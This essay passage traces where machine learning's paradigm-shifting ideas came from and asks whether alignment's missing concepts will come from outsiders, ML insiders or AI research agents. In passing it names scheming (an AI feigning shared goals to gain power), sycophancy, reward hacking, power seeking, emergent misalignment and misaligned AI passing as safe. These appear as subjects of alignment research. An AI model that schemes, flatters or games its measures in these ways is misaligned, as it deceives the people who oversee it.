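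Machine learning still draws on outside ideas, but insiders now bring them in. The central idea of diffusion models, introduced in 2015, came from thermodynamics, and that of state-space models came from control theory, but the people who built both were publishing at ML conferences. Neither has its own row in the table. Adding both would raise the number of outside ideas to seven out of ten and leave the number of outsiders by community at three.

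**Each case had a test that newcomers could win.** DARPA's contests provided one for statistical speech recognition, ImageNet for neural networks, and translation scores for the transformer. Anyone with enough computers could check the scaling laws' predictions. This pattern is more robust than the others because it does not depend on who counts as an outsider.

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study based on interviews with language researchers, describes the field before public tests as a smaller community where everybody knew one another and judged demonstrations by how impressive they seemed. With a public test, a stranger no longer needs introductions, only a better score.

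The test must be one the sceptics already respect. LeCun's networks matched or beat support vector machines on handwritten digits in the 1990s, and most of the field ignored them. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the ML researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that overcoming the stigma around deep learning took striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood, and that without ImageNet the change might still not have happened. His guess about ImageNet is hard to believe given how quickly chips and data were improving, but the rest of his account fits the evidence.

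Backpropagation and Hopfield's network are the exceptions. They spread through small, memorable demonstrations, such as the family trees and the memory that repairs itself. Their audiences were mostly outside symbolic AI, so neither had to win over the leaders who had rejected neural networks.

Tests can also narrow a field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses Koch and Peterson's complaint that boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines faded quickly after about 2014, partly because the tests suited deep learning, which improves reliably with scale. When only the best score earns a good publication, improving a proven method is safest. A benchmark therefore helps a newcomer who has a better answer to the field's question, but not someone who thinks the field is asking the wrong question, as linguists who wanted to explain language did in the 1980s.

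### A list made with hindsight

Anyone who lists machine learning's paradigm shifts in 2026 chooses them by looking back from the AI of that year. Six of the eight cases counted concern neural networks, a selection that would have seemed odd in 2000. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) warns against treating Hopfield's work as a primitive ancestor of deep learning, or reading today's phrase "Hopfield network" back into the 1980s. It describes his achievement as showing that computation can be a property of how a physical system moves among its states. Hopfield was not trying to change machine learning, so his place in the table results from what happened later.

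A historian writing in 2005 could not have included the deep learning revival, the transformer or the scaling laws. Of the five earlier cases, outsiders account for three by training, three by community, and all five by origin of the idea. Insiders do well by community largely because of the three later cases. The historian would also have given more space to support vector machines, and giving Vapnik and Jelinek separate rows would add another outsider in every column.

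Hindsight probably distorts the pattern of long delays most. Ideas that were neglected for decades and then won make good stories, while methods that caught on quickly and then faded, such as boosting, have dropped off the list of paradigm shifts. Hindsight has less effect on the pattern of new methods having a test they could win. Support vector machines rose in the 1990s because they had low error rates on shared data, and they lost to AlexNet in 2012 on the same kind of evidence.

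## What the record suggests about where alignment's missing ideas may come from

The history of machine learning supplies an argument for looking beyond ML experts for the ideas that alignment lacks. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- Alignment lacks some basic concepts, and more experiments of the present kind will not supply them.
- Machine learning once lacked basic ideas too, and many of those it needed came from outside.
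- Alignment now is enough like machine learning then for the same thing to happen again.
- So anyone looking for alignment's missing concepts should put more effort into looking outside ML.

The history only partly supports the premise about machine learning. The core idea came from another discipline in five of the eight cases, but people from another research community did the work in only three, all of which began before 1990. This supports reading other disciplines more than hiring from them. The premises about alignment are harder to check, and people who know the field well disagree about them.

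### Ngo's evidence

Ngo bases his argument on concepts that he thinks turned out to describe language models better than ML's own. One is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, such as being tested. The idea makes little sense to someone who thinks of a model only as a function fitted to data. Ngo has the impression that Ilya Sutskever moved into alignment research largely because he began to take the idea seriously after Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a talk about it at OpenAI. ML researchers now use the term, but Ngo thinks most of them could not clearly explain how a model becomes situationally aware.

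Ngo also thinks that translating ideas into ML's terms damaged some of them. "Goal misgeneralisation" is an ML-friendly name for the worry that a system trained towards one goal will learn another. Suppose researchers train a program to collect a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a game level. "Get the coin" and "go right" both fit every training example, so the examples don't determine which goal is correct. The name implies that the program missed the right answer, but Ngo thinks "correct generalisation" has no clear meaning. He blames funders, and his own past advice, for pushing alignment researchers to make such translations. He would have protected new ideas from ML researchers until the ideas were stronger.

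The history supports that advice up to a point. Neural network researchers could work on an unpopular idea in places such as the San Diego group and Hinton's CIFAR programme. But they won over the rest of the field only when they competed on its own benchmark.

Ngo also criticises alignment researchers. He thinks the concept of "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals to gain power later, is now as confused as ML's concepts were in the 2010s. In his account, most of the money and jobs are in the part of the field linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, while most of the new ideas come from people with few ties to it. His examples include writers such as Janus and nostalgebraist, who describe a language model as something that can take on many characters, or personas. Another is the former agent foundations team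 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied idealised reasoners mathematically. These people are outsiders to the best-funded part of alignment, whatever their training, so we can infer little about them from the counts from ML's history.

Commenters on the post objected to several of these claims. One called the persona work unfalsifiable and doubted that it had produced anything useful. This commenter preferred ordinary safety work at AI companies, arguing that the behaviour of current models will matter a lot if those models soon help to build their successors. Another replied that the persona idea had probably guided Owain Evans's research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. A third said that researchers rarely treat scheming as a yes-or-no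 matter and pointed to papers that distinguish several kinds.

Evans's research is the best evidence on either side, because other people can repeat the experiments. If personas explain the results, a concept from outside the mainstream has led to a finding that ML researchers accept. But the commenter was guessing about the influence, and Ngo's list of successful concepts omits the failures, as a list of successful outsiders would.

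### Whether newcomers found new fields

In an online discussion with Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer, Ngo made the broader claim that young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older people are shaped by existing paradigms and have more to lose. Dai had wondered why nobody founded the field of AI safety before about 2000, even though the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had described the danger in 1993, and why the task then fell to students. Dai had worried about an AI takeover since 1994 but had assumed that plenty of cleverer people would work on it.

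Dai answered that cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory all had much more established founders. Ngo objected that Gregory Chaitin was quite young when he co-invented algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The founders of four of these fields were a mixture:

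| Field | Established founders | Young or little-known founders |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of computation | Alonzo Church, a Princeton professor | Alan Turing, in his early twenties |
| Game theory | John von Neumann, a famous mathematician; Oskar Morgenstern, an economist | – |
| Algorithmic information theory | Andrey Kolmogorov, a leading Soviet mathematician | Chaitin, a student; Ray Solomonoff, working largely alone |
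| Public-key cryptography | Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor | Whitfield Diffie, who had no doctorate; Ralph Merkle, a student |

Dai is right about game theory, but the other three fields had both kinds of founder. Ngo and Dai were also partly talking about different things, since Ngo grouped outsiders with the young and Dai's reply was about people's standing. Von Neumann, for example, was a leading mathematician but a newcomer to economics.

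Dai conceded that these fields were narrower and more mathematical than AI safety, and that founding a field may require different things from changing an existing one. Alignment has existed for about two decades, so ML's record is probably a better guide to it than the origins of game theory. Ngo described the field's present state as a "half-paradigm" of ML-based safety research, built by Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and a few others. He said its results had not been impressive enough for it to take over completely.

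### The case for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, made a more specific case for outsiders. They started from the plan of teaching an AI human values by asking people many questions, and pointed out that people answer badly because they have biases, lack specialist knowledge and have limited time to think. The right answer also sometimes depends on local custom. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return, and communities differ on what counts as fair.

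Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play the part of the AI, so that researchers could study how well a training method works with human judges before the technology was ready. These experiments need no ML, but they need someone who can design studies of human reasoning. OpenAI announced their paper in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which said that most safety researchers' ML background was not enough for this and that the company planned to hire social scientists.

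This argument is stronger than a general appeal to outsiders because Irving and Askell name a task, the skill it requires, and the reason ML training doesn't provide that skill. They wanted people to stand in for AI because the AI of 2019 could not discuss a difficult moral question. Current models can, so researchers can now study people judging real AI systems, but they still need to know how well people judge.

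Aviation offers a precedent. In the 1990s David Woods, a psychologist by training, and Nadine Sarter studied accidents and near misses in which the automation worked as designed but the pilots misunderstood what it was doing. Their work on "automation surprises" gave engineers a concept they had not gotten from reliability tests.

*A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* takes the argument much further, listing dozens of relevant subjects, from control theory to immunology. It recommends that AI safety copy the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico where experts from different fields work on shared problems. Its author wants people who each know a few subjects deeply, instead of alignment researchers who know a little about many, and estimates that fewer than ten people in AI safety know most of the subjects deeply. The list is too long to help a funder much in choosing.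 A similar list for ML in 1970 would not have helped much either, since few people would have picked out research on rounding errors.

A commenter on Ngo's post describes a more practical difficulty. The commenter wants to apply a school of cognitive science that treats thinking as something the body and its surroundings take part in. Alignment researchers who could build on the idea find its reasoning style foreign, and those who understand it lack the technical training to pursue it. Werbos was in much the same position at Harvard in the 1970s.

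### Where three current methods came from

The strongest evidence that alignment's missing ideas may come from insiders is that people fluent in ML built the alignment methods now in use.

**Learning from human feedback.** People compare two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give outputs scores that predict these choices. If it gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores. Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. The formula for the probability came from statisticians who ranked competitors from paired comparisons, and the psychologist Louis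 Thurstone had studied such comparisons in the 1920s. The method is a standard part of training chatbots, although AI systems now make many of the comparisons. A known weakness is that people often prefer answers that flatter them.

A unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of activity patterns and describes each state of the network as a sum of a few of them. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4, and the collection contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state can be described as three times the first pattern plus four times the second, for a total of 7, or as five times the third, for a total of 5. Training penalises the total, so it favours the description with the single pattern. Researchers then look at which texts activate that pattern.

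Sparse coding comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and the psychologist David Field showed that applying it to natural photographs produces patterns like the edges that simple cells detect. Olshausen had earned his doctorate in the Caltech programme that grew up around Hopfield's work, and in 2021 he and LeCun co-wrote a paper that applied sparse coding to a transformer. Olah's team at Anthropic and an independent group made the autoencoder version popular in 2023. Researchers disagree about how useful it is. Anthropic has built further tools on a variant of it, but DeepMind's interpretability team gave it lower priority in 2025 after a much simpler classifier proved better at detecting harmful requests.

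**Debate.** Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In Irving and Askell's example, the systems argue about whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. One objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know any of this in advance. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 and supported it with an argument from complexity theory. A judge who can only make quick checks can verify a claim if one expert supplies a short proof. If two perfect opponents expose each other's errors, the same judge can in theory settle a much larger class of questions, including who wins many board games with perfect play.

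In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59 to 89 per cent. In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that people answering questions about stories they had not read were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. In 2026, debate is still mainly a research subject. Irving and Askell warned that it may amplify a judge's existing tendencies, helping careful judges and making biased ones worse.

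| | Human feedback | Sparse autoencoders | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Mostly computer science | ML, some neuroscience | Computer science, physics |
| Community at the time | OpenAI and DeepMind | Anthropic and independent researchers | OpenAI |
| Origin of the core idea | Psychology, statistics | Neuroscience | Complexity theory |
| Who made it work and spread it | OpenAI, through ChatGPT | Anthropic | Several research groups |
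| Reception | Industry standard | Great interest, then doubts | Interest, little practical use |

In all three cases, as with reinforcement learning and convolutional networks, insiders developed an idea from another discipline. Complexity theory is the closest of these disciplines, since Christiano had studied theoretical computer science.

This evidence is biased toward people at AI companies, who had the models and money to turn ideas into working methods. It also concerns methods rather than the concepts Ngo is interested in. People outside mainstream ML named several of the problems that insiders now work on. In 2015, MIRI researchers and a colleague at Oxford introduced "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The concept of situational awareness followed a similar route.

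### How alignment differs from machine learning

Most of the ML newcomers who succeeded could prove themselves on a benchmark, but alignment has no agreed score for its hardest questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how little safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher's scores favoured the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

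Agreement rose to 68 per cent when the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and the team counted only judgements made with strong confidence. Estimated agreement was 77 per cent on the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The figures come from a small group who judged proposals written by one AI, and real proposals may differ more in quality. Still, the figures suggest that a newcomer's success could depend heavily on who reads the proposal. Members of a panel drawn from one community may also undervalue the same kinds of idea, which would not show up in a measure of agreement.

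Delay could also be more dangerous in alignment than it was in machine learning. Sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's thesis and the paper that made backpropagation famous, and the delay caused no disaster. If a concept needed for controlling very capable AI took as long to spread, those systems might be built before it was widely known.

Access to the most advanced models has also become harder. Hinton programmed backpropagation in a weekend, and Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in his bedroom, but only a company's staff and chosen partners can examine the inside of its strongest models. This affects some research less than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did most of their experiments on open models with between 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and each training run took about half an hour on one chip.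 The resulting methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But to test the approach on a leading model, they used an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which nobody outside Anthropic could have done.

### AI systems as a third source

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI systems can do alignment research themselves. They chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, flattery (sycophancy) and being tricked into helping with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results.

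Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's starting performance and a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. For example, a method that raises one benchmark from 0.5 to 0.8 and another from 0.6 to 0.7 closes 60 and 25 per cent of the gaps, so it scores 39 per cent. The score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods scored between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how success is measured). On all ten failures, the best methods also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

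Twenty-eight people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years spent up to eight hours each on an idea. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. But they also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

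*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the study by Chen and colleagues, describes how conventional the agents were. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, as a 2023 paper had suggested. On power seeking, 95 per cent used one family of methods. When the team accepted only proposals that another AI judged to be new, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In a separate audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So the agents worked like well-read insiders unless the team required new ideas, and the human experts were no more original by this measure.

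Agents have also done well on weak-to-strong generalisation, another scored problem. A weaker model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI cleverer than they are. Ngo thought the project unpromising from the start because it stayed within ML's concepts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to Claude agents, which outperformed human researchers. Anthropic reports that nine agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost to weak supervision, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. If Ngo is right, the agents did very well, at low cost, on a badly chosen problem.

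AI systems do worse at choosing the question. Baig and colleagues asked 19 models to choose between the proposals in their 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers 60 per cent of the time. That is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would typically get about 60 per cent right. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some skill. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the team swapped the order of the two proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on general tests of agents, scored near chance.

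*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested models on a larger scale, with more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four research areas. It gave the models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models chose tasks and general methods similar to those in the papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Scoring by resemblance could penalise a brilliant idea that nobody else had, so experts also judged proposals without knowing who had written them. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that matched no human paper.

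Owen (2026) concluded in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, that AI could not yet automate AI research as a whole, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Neither *TASTE* nor *IdeaTaste* asked a model to come up with a concept like situational awareness. Such a test would need judges who could recognise a good concept before it had proved useful, and the ten researchers in *TASTE* hardly agreed even on ordinary proposals.

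Some companies plan to hand over alignment research to AI anyway, starting with the parts that are easiest to check. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, warn that this could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research never try to sabotage it. When a question has no reliable score, people have to judge the agents' work themselves, and their mistakes let errors through.

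frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, suggests giving the agents only tasks with a number that anyone can verify. Human researchers would then have more time to work out how AI might cause harm and to decide what is worth measuring. For that work, Irving and Askell's social scientists may be as well prepared as an ML engineer.
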